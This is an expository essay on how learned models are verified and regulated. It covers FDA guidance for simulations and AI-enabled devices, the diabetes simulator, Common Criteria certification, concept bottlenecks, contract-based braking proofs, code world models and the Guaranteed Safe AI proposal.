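A hospital using a network that reads chest X-rays can name the hazard (a missed collapsed lung), require the network to detect 95% of cases, and measure whether it does. But nobody can trace that requirement to a specific part of the network, because no identifiable group of weights carries it out. If the network fails on films from one scanner, its developers can't look up the part responsible. If they retrain it to fix the problem, they have to repeat all the other tests.

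Developers can still trace many of the requirements around a network. Arief, Khatim and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications*, present software that links each requirement to its test results. Their example is a service that diagnoses disease from medical images and must abstain when the image quality is too poor. To make this measurable, the developers use a network that gives each image a blur score, and they require the service to abstain whenever the score is above 0.35. A test checks that it abstains on every image in a blurred set. A further requirement, that small changes to the pixels never bring a blurred image's score below the threshold, needs a formal proof. If the proof attempt fails without finding a counterexample, the software records the result as inconclusive, and the requirement stays open.

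These requirements govern when the service may answer, but not whether its diagnosis is right. The blur score also comes from a learned network, so an image with an unfamiliar kind of blur might get a low score and pass.

A complete set of links can also look more reassuring than it should. The software checks how a requirement is worded but not what it means. In the version Arief and colleagues describe, its connectors to two common machine-learning libraries record a pass by default without evaluating the acceptance criteria, so each project has to supply its own check. The researchers tested the software on its own 36 requirements and on artificial specifications, but not on a real diagnostic product.

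### A certificate needs a list

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as routers and operating systems, and more than thirty countries recognise certificates issued under it. The vendor writes down what the product does, and an accredited laboratory checks each claim. If a vendor claims that a router supports twelve named encryption settings, an evaluator tests each one and may find that only nine work.

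*SoK*, written by a former evaluator, explains why this procedure does not carry over to learned components. A claim is a list that testers check entry by entry, but a learned component's behaviour is "a learned function, not a list". A vendor can list a router's encryption settings but not all the files that a malware detector should flag. Testers also have to discover a learned component's typical failures, such as errors on inputs designed to fool it, because nobody can specify them in advance. A certificate covers one version in one configuration, so changing the weights creates a product that the laboratory has not examined.

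Checklists have gaps even for ordinary products. Evaluators test each setting separately, so they may never test two together. They also look for security flaws, but no checklist can cover how to find an unknown one, and the depth of the search depends on their skill and the time left. One certified device for entering card PINs could be defeated by pushing a paperclip through a small hole in the case onto an internal communication line. With a learned component, far more of the evaluation is an open-ended search for unknown flaws.

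*SoK* draws on public documents and one person's work at one American laboratory between 2019 and 2021. It bases its argument about learned components on how the scheme works, not on evaluations of such products. The argument is still strong because nobody has proposed a workable list for even one kind of classifier.

Frequent updates cause trouble for ordinary certified products too. When a vendor issues a security patch, customers must either install it and run an uncertified version, or keep running software with a known flaw. One possible remedy in *SoK* is to certify the process that produces new versions and evaluate only a sample of them. No certification scheme has a workable version of this yet, but American medical regulators have adopted a related idea for learned devices.

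### How the FDA assesses simulations

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate guidance for explicit models and learned ones. Its final guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), covers models based on physics or known mechanisms, which manufacturers use to test a device in simulation or build into the device's software. It excludes statistical and machine-learning models.

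Pathmanathan (2024), an FDA scientist, set out the nine steps in a public presentation, using the example of a device that must not crack from fatigue.

1. State the question about the real world that the model will help to answer. "Is the device safe?" is too broad, but "Will it resist fatigue fracture under the worst expected load?" is acceptable.
2. State the context of use, meaning what the model will calculate and what other evidence, such as laboratory tests, will count alongside it.
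3. Assess the risk that a wrong result leads to a harmful decision, and how serious the harm would be.
4. Choose the evidence to collect.
5. Decide how thorough each piece of evidence must be, given the risk. A laboratory comparison might use one sample of the device, several, or enough for a statistical conclusion.
6. Explain in advance why this evidence should be sufficient.
7. Carry out the plan.
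8. Judge whether the results support the intended use, including any goals that the model missed.
9. Write a report on the model's credibility, separate from the results of the simulation.

A developer could apply most of these steps to a neural network, but the main difference would be the evidence. The FDA recommends showing that the program solves its equations correctly, estimating the numerical error, and showing that the model can reproduce real-world results. A network has no equations for disease that a reviewer could compare with its code, so its developer has to rely almost entirely on comparing its outputs with reality.

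For models that combine mechanistic and learned parts, the guidance covers only the mechanistic part. Pathmanathan's examples of these hybrids include a learned model trained to reproduce the results of a physical simulation, much as the ACAS Xu networks reproduce a table. The framework would help a reviewer assess the simulation, but not how accurately the network reproduces its results.

Assessing explicit models is also an unsolved problem. The FDA's *Credibility of Computational Models Program* lists a lack of established good practice and of tools for assessing credibility. But commenters generally praised the approach of the draft simulation guidance, according to Craven (2022) in *Commenters seek improvements in FDA's computational modeling draft guidance*.

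### The simulator that replaced animal tests

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin. An artificial pancreas measures their blood glucose, and a control program decides how much insulin a pump should deliver. Too much insulin causes dangerously low blood glucose, so developers used to try these programs on animals before people. On 18 January 2008 the FDA accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padua as a substitute for the animal trials. According to Cobelli (2022), one of the simulator's developers, the first approval of a human trial on simulation evidence alone came three months later.

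*In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* describes how the simulator models the stomach, the gut, glucose and insulin separately, and also imitates the errors of glucose sensors and pumps. Its developers created 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children) by drawing parameter values from distributions that describe real people with the disease. Each virtual patient has 26 parameters, according to the University of Virginia. The simulator runs a day of treatment in under two seconds, so developers of a control program can test it on every virtual patient, with any pattern of meals, before testing it on a person.

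The FDA accepted the simulator 15 years before it issued the nine steps, but it had already set a narrow context of use. Developers could use the simulator to reject bad control programs before a human trial, but not to replace the trial. The review *Diabetes Technology* stresses that good results in the simulator do not guarantee good results in patients.

*The university of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces* (2014) reports that hypoglycaemia was much more frequent in later trials of artificial pancreases than in the simulator. The simulator's 2008 and 2013 versions also left out how the body's response to insulin changes over the day, so a virtual patient who ate the same meal at breakfast and at dinner had the same rise in glucose. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* reports that the 2017 version added this variation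 and the early-morning rise in glucose that many patients have.

A specialist who read the original equations could have seen that nothing in them depended on the time of day. The developers could later add a time-of-day effect to a model whose other parts they understood. But the FDA had accepted the simulator without that effect, and only trials in patients showed how badly the simulator underestimated hypoglycaemia. Here, the explicit structure seems to have helped more with repairing the model than with finding its faults.

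### What the FDA asks of learned devices

The main document for devices that contain learned models is the FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025). It describes the model as "part of the mechanism of action" of the device. Reviewers can't read this mechanism as they could read a simulator's equations, so the FDA asks for a detailed account of the data that produced it.

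Manufacturers should report where and when they collected the data, how they cleaned them, who labelled them, and how much the labellers disagreed. They should keep the test data away from the model's developers and generally collect them from hospitals that did not supply the training data. The FDA suggests that test data from at least three hospitals or health systems in different parts of the United States may be appropriate. It warns that a model can learn to rely on cues such as a particular scanner or the ruler in a photograph of a melanoma, and that this is especially hard to detect if the test data contain the same cues.

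Manufacturers should also state who will use the device, in what setting, for which patients and with which scanners. This statement serves as a partial specification. Reviewers can use it to determine which patients and machines the test data should represent, although it doesn't describe what pneumonia looks like.

In its draft guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe a model and its training in enough detail for a competent specialist to produce an equivalent one. Such a description doesn't fully determine how the model will behave. D'Amour and colleagues found that two kidney models trained by the same procedure reacted differently to the same changes in patient records. A reviewer therefore also needs to know exactly which version the manufacturer tested, and the FDA asks for any differences between that version and the one released.

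The table compares some of the FDA's other recommendations with faults of the kinds that researchers have found in clinical models.

| Recommendation | A fault it could reveal | A fault it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test at hospitals that supplied no training data | Reliance on a marker that only the training hospital uses | Reliance on a treatment visible at every hospital, such as a chest tube |
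| Report results by hospital, equipment, sex, age, race and form of disease | Failure on one make of scanner | Failure in a group that nobody listed |
| Compare clinicians' performance with and without the device | Advice that clinicians misread or ignore | Growing dependence on the device over several years |
| Test foreseeable changes in the input | A diagnosis that changes with the contrast | A change that nobody foresaw |
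| Monitor performance after sale | A decline after a hospital changes its scanners | Errors in patients whose true diagnosis nobody establishes |

Results for a subgroup may also be too imprecise to reveal a problem. The FDA does not expect a statistically firm result for every group unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about it. If a device detects the disease in 36 of 40 older patients, its true sensitivity in older patients could be anywhere from about 76% to 97%.

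The FDA says that testing before sale may not be able to control every risk, because patients, equipment and clinicians' habits change. Yet it generally does not require a plan for monitoring devices after sale if they take the 510(k) route, though it can make monitoring a condition of authorization for new types of device and for those that need full approval. Under 510(k), a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The earlier device need not contain any AI if the new one has the same intended use and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. In effect, the earlier device serves as the standard in place of a written specification.

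### Agreeing on changes before they happen

A manufacturer that retrains its model ordinarily has to determine whether the change needs a new application to the FDA. The FDA lets it instead submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes in advance. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024 (Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, 2024) and issued it again in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the guidance also covers which changes still need a new application.

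A manufacturer might plan to retrain an X-ray model on images from new scanners and release the result only if it passes the same tests as the old version. *SoK* proposes something similar, which is to certify a process instead of a single version. The FDA would not review the retrained model before release, so it would rely on the planned tests to catch any new fault. But if the manufacturer uses the same test images for many updates, it may gradually select models that suit those particular images.

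The broader draft of January 2025, on data, testing and monitoring, has moved more slowly. The FDA put finalising it on its second-priority list for fiscal 2026. It moved to the top list for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*), but was still a draft at the beginning of October 2026. Manufacturers will be able to depart from even the final version's recommendations if they meet the legal requirements.

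### Devices that generate text

A classifier for collapsed lungs has one task, so its manufacturer can at least measure how often it is right. Devices built on generative AI may accept open-ended inputs and perform several tasks (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), so even a list of tasks to test may be incomplete. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked in a discussion paper how it should assess and monitor such devices. The law firm Katten notes that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no policy change.

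The paper considers how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A program that explains a test result to a patient would rank lower on independence than one that orders treatment. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* calls the approach "competency-based". If this leads to tests that resemble medical exams, the FDA will have to guard against models giving correct answers without relying on the image, as Gu and colleagues found GPT-5 did.

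### Road vehicles and the EU AI Act

For self-driving vehicles, several standards call for developers to argue that their systems are safe and to support the argument with evidence. Arief and colleagues name ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles, ISO 21448 on the safety of the intended functionality, and UL 4600 on autonomous products. ISO 21448 covers hazards that can arise when nothing has broken, for instance because a camera system does not recognise an unusual obstacle.

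Developers can make the argument that a vehicle is safe manageable by defining an operational design domain, the conditions in which the vehicle is meant to drive, such as mapped city streets in dry weather. They can then divide the argument into smaller claims about detecting pedestrians, braking in time and stopping when a sensor fails, and attach test results to each. A critic can challenge any of these claims, much like an assumption in an explicit model, but the structure is in the argument and not in the vehicle's network.

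For systems classed as high-risk, Article 11 of the European Union's AI Act requires technical documentation showing that the system complies with the Act. Under an annex, this documentation must include the metrics used and dated and signed test logs and reports. These records let an auditor establish who tested which version and what they found. They are much less useful for deciding whether the developers chose the right tests, because a signed log of excellent results on held-out data can be accurate even if the model depends on the side markers on a hospital's X-rays.

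### Disagreement about whether this is enough

*Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions* (McCarty, 2025) reports that two major trade associations argued the FDA's 2025 draft was at least partly redundant with its existing guidance. Their complaint about duplicated paperwork is reasonable, but general software guidance would not necessarily lead a manufacturer to check for a cue shared by the training and test images.

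The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports judging generative devices by their independence and the consequences of their errors. It also warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, rather than regulate them as commercial devices or leave them unregulated. Three experts interviewed for RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* supported his plan. According to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*, some legal experts question how far the FDA's authority extends over devices that can do a doctor's work.

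A more basic difficulty is deciding how good the evidence has to be. The FDA's draft sets no general pass mark, and neither do the criteria of Durán and Jongsma that Grote found too vague. The manufacturer has to state its criteria for success before the study and justify them clinically, and the FDA judges whether the results are good enough for that device. Some flexibility is unavoidable, because no single threshold would suit both a screening tool and a program that gives insulin. But a manufacturer can follow every recommendation on data and testing and still not know in advance what result the FDA will accept.

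## Can explicit structure be added to a learned model or recovered from it?

Regulators mostly respond to a missing specification by asking for more evidence about a model's behaviour. Researchers have also tried to supply some of the missing structure by building known facts into a network, making it report named findings, surrounding it with components that engineers can specify, or replacing it with a program or an equation. Each approach gives an auditor something definite to check, but usually part of the system is still learned.

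### Fixing the direction of a drug's effect

Doctors give drugs that raise blood pressure mainly to patients whose pressure is falling, so a network trained on their records can learn that these drugs lower blood pressure. Pharmacologists know the true direction of the effect. Xu, Konz and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Constrained Intervention Effects for Domain-Generalizable ICU World Models*, built this knowledge into PhysioWorld, a network that predicts the heart rate, breathing rate, blood oxygen and blood pressure of intensive care patients. They wrote 70 rules for 28 drugs, each giving only the direction of an effect, such as that norepinephrine raises mean blood pressure or midazolam slows breathing.

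An ordinary prediction doesn't separate a drug's effect from the course of the illness. PhysioWorld therefore runs the same network twice, once with the recorded doses and once with the doses of those drugs set to zero. The difference is the network's estimate of what the drugs did, and a linear map converts it into vital signs. Let y be the estimated effect on one vital sign, and let σ be +1 if the drugs should raise it and −1 if they should lower it. The corrected effect is

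σ × max(σy, 0)

If a patient is on norepinephrine, the correction keeps the network's estimate of a 6-unit rise in mean pressure but changes an estimated 4-unit fall to 0. The corrected value goes back into the network's internal state, so it also affects later predictions. No rule applies when two drugs push a vital sign in opposite directions, as norepinephrine and the sedative propofol do.

Xu and colleagues tested the method under changed treatment practice by training it on the quarter of treated patients who received the lowest doses of a type of drug and testing it on the quarter who received the highest. They also did the reverse. The table shows the average error over nine measurements, each in its own unit, for heart and circulatory patients in the MIMIC-IV database.

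| | Ordinary test | Changed dosing of blood pressure drugs | Changed dosing of sedatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the last measurement | 10.57 | 10.83 | 10.91 |
| Same network without drug rules | 7.95 | 11.15 | 11.60 |
| Rules applied only to the final output | 7.92 | 9.65 | 9.38 |
| PhysioWorld | 7.95 | 9.42 | 9.21 |

Without the rules, the network did worse under changed dosing than a program that repeats the last measurement. Adding the rules fixed this without worsening results on the ordinary test. However, the simpler method of correcting only the final output achieved about nine-tenths of the improvement. PhysioWorld's further advantage was statistically clear in these patients, but not in the four other groups tested with changed sedative dosing. The rules applied to only 13% of the scored predictions, so the size of the improvement is surprising. A breakdown by vital sign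 would help explain it.

The controls show that the benefit came from the pharmacology and not from the mere presence of a constraint. Averaged over five kinds of shift, PhysioWorld's error was 19.8% lower than that of repeating the last measurement, compared with 5.3% lower for the network without rules. When the researchers reversed a quarter of the rules, the reduction fell to 12.1%. When they reversed all of them, the predictions were 5.8% worse than repeating the last measurement. The researchers also estimated the directions from the patient records instead of from pharmacology. These estimates matched pharmacology for only 48% of the pairs of drug and vital sign, about as often as chance, and almost all of the benefit disappeared, as confounding by indication would lead us to expect.

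A doctor can read the 70 rules and dispute any of them. The rule that a fluid bolus raises blood pressure, for instance, does not hold for every patient. The network still learns the size of each effect from confounded records. Where a rule applied, the correction changed 54% to 61% of the estimates, so the network's own estimate had the wrong sign more than half the time. Setting such an estimate to zero removes the wrong direction but does not give the correct size of the effect. The tests also used patients whose doctors had chosen the doses, so the results don't establish what a different dose would have done for the same patient.

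### Named findings between the image and the diagnosis

A concept bottleneck model first predicts findings that people have named, then calculates its diagnosis from those findings alone. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues popularised the design in 2020. One of their models read knee X-rays for ten findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and used them to grade arthritis about as accurately as an ordinary network. A radiologist who sees that the model has missed a bone spur can correct that value, and the model then recalculates the grade.

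An auditor can compare each finding with a radiologist's reading, and can read the final step if it is a simple formula. The step from pixels to findings is still an ordinary network, which could report bone spurs because of a mark that one clinic puts on its films. Someone also has to label thousands of images with every finding, which costs much more than labelling them with only a diagnosis.

A less obvious problem is leakage, in which the findings carry information about something else. This can happen because findings are usually given as probabilities. Suppose that, for equally narrowed joints, the network outputs 0.81 on films from hospital A and 0.84 on films from hospital B. A radiologist would read both as "probably narrowed", but the final step can use the difference to tell the hospitals apart. If arthritis is more common at hospital B, training encourages the network to encode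 the hospital this way, especially if the developers train both steps together. In a 2021 demonstration with handwritten digits, the only two concepts were "this is a 4" and "this is a 5". From these two values, a model could tell odd digits from even ones much better than chance, even on pictures that showed neither a 4 nor a 5.

Rounding each finding to yes or no removes most of this extra information. But if the list of findings is incomplete, rounding also lowers accuracy, because the model can no longer pass on what the list leaves out. Some designers add a few unnamed values to recover the accuracy, but an auditor can't interpret them. An auditor could test for leakage by checking whether the model's ten values identify the hospital better than radiologists' readings of the same ten findings do.

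### From a bound on perception error to a proof about braking

Engineers can sometimes prove properties of a system that contains a neural network without explaining how the network works. They write a contract for each component that states what it assumes and what it guarantees.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a distant stationary obstacle, and a network estimates the distance ten times a second. There are three contracts:

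- **Perception:** the estimate is never more than 3 metres too long.
- **Controller:** it brakes fully whenever the estimate is 30 metres or less.
- **Brakes:** they slow the car by at least 8 metres per second every second.

The car needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop, and travels 2 metres between estimates. When the network makes its first estimate at a true distance of 27 metres or less, the obstacle is still more than 25 metres away, because it was more than 27 metres away at the previous estimate. The new estimate is at most 27 + 3 = 30 metres, so the controller brakes and the car stops in time. This proof works for any network that meets the perception contract. If the developers retrain the network, they have to check that contract again but can keep the rest of the proof.

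*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents software that combines such contracts. Its example car takes the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera with a learned model. The radar's manufacturer guarantees accurate readings if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees them if there is no rain or snow. When both guarantees hold, at least two of the three readings are accurate, so the median is accurate even if the camera's reading is wrong. The researchers proved this in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

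The proof covered 35% of the situations in the simulation, so the researchers could spend all their testing time on the other 65%. After eight hours, they could state with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of cases. Eight hours of testing the whole car without contracts gave a bound of only 91.55%. The proof for the 35% does not depend on the learned component. To represent the camera, the simulation used the true distance plus a small random error instead of an actual network. The researchers assumed that the braking contract held instead of testing it, and they left the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

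In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025), Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues applied a related method to a real object detector, YOLO11, in the driving simulator CARLA. A detector sometimes misses an obstacle, so they bounded its probability of success instead of its error in metres. They divided the distance to the obstacle into bins and counted how often the detector succeeded in each. For example, if it detected the obstacle in 150 of 200 images taken between 40 and 45 metres away, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 68% to 81%. They used stricter intervals than this so that all of them were likely to be correct at once. The probability of detection also changes within each bin, so they fitted a smooth curve to all the data and widened each interval at both ends by the curve's change across that bin. If that change were five percentage points, the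 interval in the example would become 63% to 86%. A model checker then calculated the lowest and highest probabilities of a safe stop compatible with all the intervals.

To check the result, the team simulated 500 approaches from 50 metres at 20 metres per second, and the car crashed in 330 of them. The calculated range was consistent with this crash rate for every interval width they tried, while the results of an earlier method that used raw detection rates without confidence intervals never were. The analysis with intervals would have correctly shown an engineer that the car was unsafe.

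Even so, the bound on the network is estimated from a sample. The proof assumes that the fitted curve captures how much detection varies within each interval, which Cleaveland and colleagues say was largely true in their experiments. The confidence intervals also treat the images as independent, although the 181,000 images came from only 500 drives, all with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle.

Sampling under the wrong conditions can make a bound misleading. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) studied TaxiNet, a network that helps aircraft follow the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet estimated the aircraft's heading correctly for 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. The researchers measured its errors separately in each condition and derived a bound on the probability of leaving the centre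 line for any sequence of bright and dark stretches. An expert has to list the conditions beforehand, so the bound does not cover fog unless the list includes it and images were collected in fog.

### World models written as code

If the rules of a domain can be stated, a language model can write them as a program, which people can read and test. Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues reported experiments of this kind in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (September 2026). One of their small worlds simulates a software team, tracking the number of unfinished tasks, shortcuts in the code ("debt") and bugs. One rule adds a bug for every four units of debt, rounded down. A language model received the rules in plain English and wrote a program to calculate the next state from the current one.

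In three such worlds, the programs reproduced all 24 test runs of 20 steps exactly. The same language model, given the same rules but asked to predict each next state directly, completed none of them. Errors add up over a run, so even at 95% accuracy per step, only 36% of 20-step runs would be entirely correct. The model had only 7 billion parameters, and today's leading models would probably make far fewer errors per step. A program would still have an advantage, because an auditor can find the particular line that contains a wrong rule.

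The task is much harder if nobody supplies the rules. When the language model was given 1,000 recorded transitions and had to infer the program, it answered only 43% of test questions correctly. A small neural network trained on the same transitions scored 40% on numbers of the usual size but zero when the numbers were ten times larger, while the inferred program still scored 43%. Two larger language models did no better, at 33% and 43%. The recorded actions were random and rarely produced enough debt to reveal the rule about bugs, so the data did not determine the answer, as with the early epidemic counts. In another experiment, a program chose actions to distinguish among 108 possible sets of rules and needed an average of 11.2 observations to find the right one. Random actions never identified two of the five hidden sets within the limit.

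A "verified" program can still be incorrect, because the automatic checks establish only that it runs and respects stated invariants, such as a count never falling below zero. When a weaker language model wrote the programs, all of them passed these checks, but none was fully correct.

Schwoebel and colleagues also used code worlds to produce training examples for language models. On short puzzles about transforming lists, a model trained on 128 rules solved 40% of puzzles with new rules, compared with 6% after training on wrong answers. But the result is still a learned model, so people can't read it as they can the programs. Training helped most on tasks that took only a few steps of reasoning, and the approach failed on abstract patterns in photographs. The researchers limit their claims to domains whose state and rules people can write down, such as inventories and schedules. The lead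 author works for Quome, the company behind the software they used.

### Recovering an equation from a trained network

Symbolic regression found no consistent force law in the orbit transformer, but it can sometimes turn a trained network into an equation. In 2022 Pablo Lemos, Miles Cranmer and colleagues used it to recover Newton's law of gravitation from a different kind of network, trained on 30 years of positions of the sun, planets and large moons. They designed the network to calculate a force between each pair of bodies, add up the forces on each body, and divide by its mass to get its acceleration. They then applied symbolic regression to the part that calculated the pairwise force. The method also estimated the masses without being given them.

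This success depended on explicit structure that the researchers put in beforehand. They assumed Newton's second and third laws of motion, and that the force does not depend on where the system is or which way it faces. Those assumptions left only one unknown function, whose inputs had physical meanings.

An extracted formula can also be more accurate than the network it came from on data unlike the training data. In earlier work on simulated dark matter, Cranmer and colleagues trained a network to predict the density of matter around each clump, and extracted a new formula from it. The formula's average error was larger than the network's on the kind of data used in training (0.081 against 0.063), but smaller on denser regions left out of training (0.089 against 0.142). Researchers can check such a formula's units, test its predictions and discard the network, leaving a final model in which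 only the fitted constants are learned.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed combining explicit structure and proof for AI systems in general. The framework has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically what happens when the system acts, a safety specification that defines which results are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification in that world model, or at least puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The AI system itself can stay unreadable, as the network in the braking example did.

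"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks possible world models by how much assurance each would give. A trained black-box simulator ranks near the bottom. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved consistent with the laws of physics rank higher still. The paper ranks specifications in a similar way. A rule in ordinary English that another opaque AI interprets is near the bottom, and a complete formal statement of everything people want is at the top.

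One objection is that the proposal moves the difficulty into the world model and the specification. Proving that a car never hits a pedestrian requires a model of how pedestrians move and a definition of a pedestrian. The proposal allows a specification to use a neural network to recognise such concepts, but then the proof is only as reliable as that network. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world, that the most serious threats are too complex to model, and that nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough.

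Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection about complexity and gave three replies. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound is correct but may be weak. If ε is one in a thousand, a proof covering 1,000 steps guarantees only a 37% probability of safety. Raising that to 99.9% would require an ε of about one in a million, and evidence for that figure. For human behaviour, they suggest listing everything a person might do and proving safety in every case. A list long enough to be realistic might leave a car with no safe action except staying parked.

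Another reply is that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably must operate in a world that can be modelled accurately. I find this the weakest of the three replies, because such an AI might have an implicit world model that nobody can read. It also needs to predict only the results of its own plan, whereas a guarantee has to cover every relevant effect of everything the AI might do.

Dalrymple and colleagues' remaining reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is useful because engineers can then test an assumption separately, such as the 3-metre limit in the braking example. But it doesn't show that people can write adequate assumptions for an open-ended system, such as their own example of a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about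 the person and the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm.

Since 2025 the clearest progress has been in producing proofs. Dickson had doubted that AI would help enough with formal verification in time. Vin and colleagues wrote the Lean proofs for their braking example by hand, which took a long time. Claude Code, an AI program, wrote the proofs for a similar drone example in a few minutes. Lean checks each proof, so nobody has to trust the program that wrote it. Language models can now also write small world models as code, and automating that step was another goal of the 2024 proposal.

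Researchers have made less progress on the world models and specifications themselves. The braking and drone examples have short, physical requirements, such as keeping a minimum distance. Their guarantees hold only in simulators that nobody has proved faithful to real roads or weather. A comparable guarantee for a pneumonia model would need a formal account of how the disease changes an X-ray, which nobody has.
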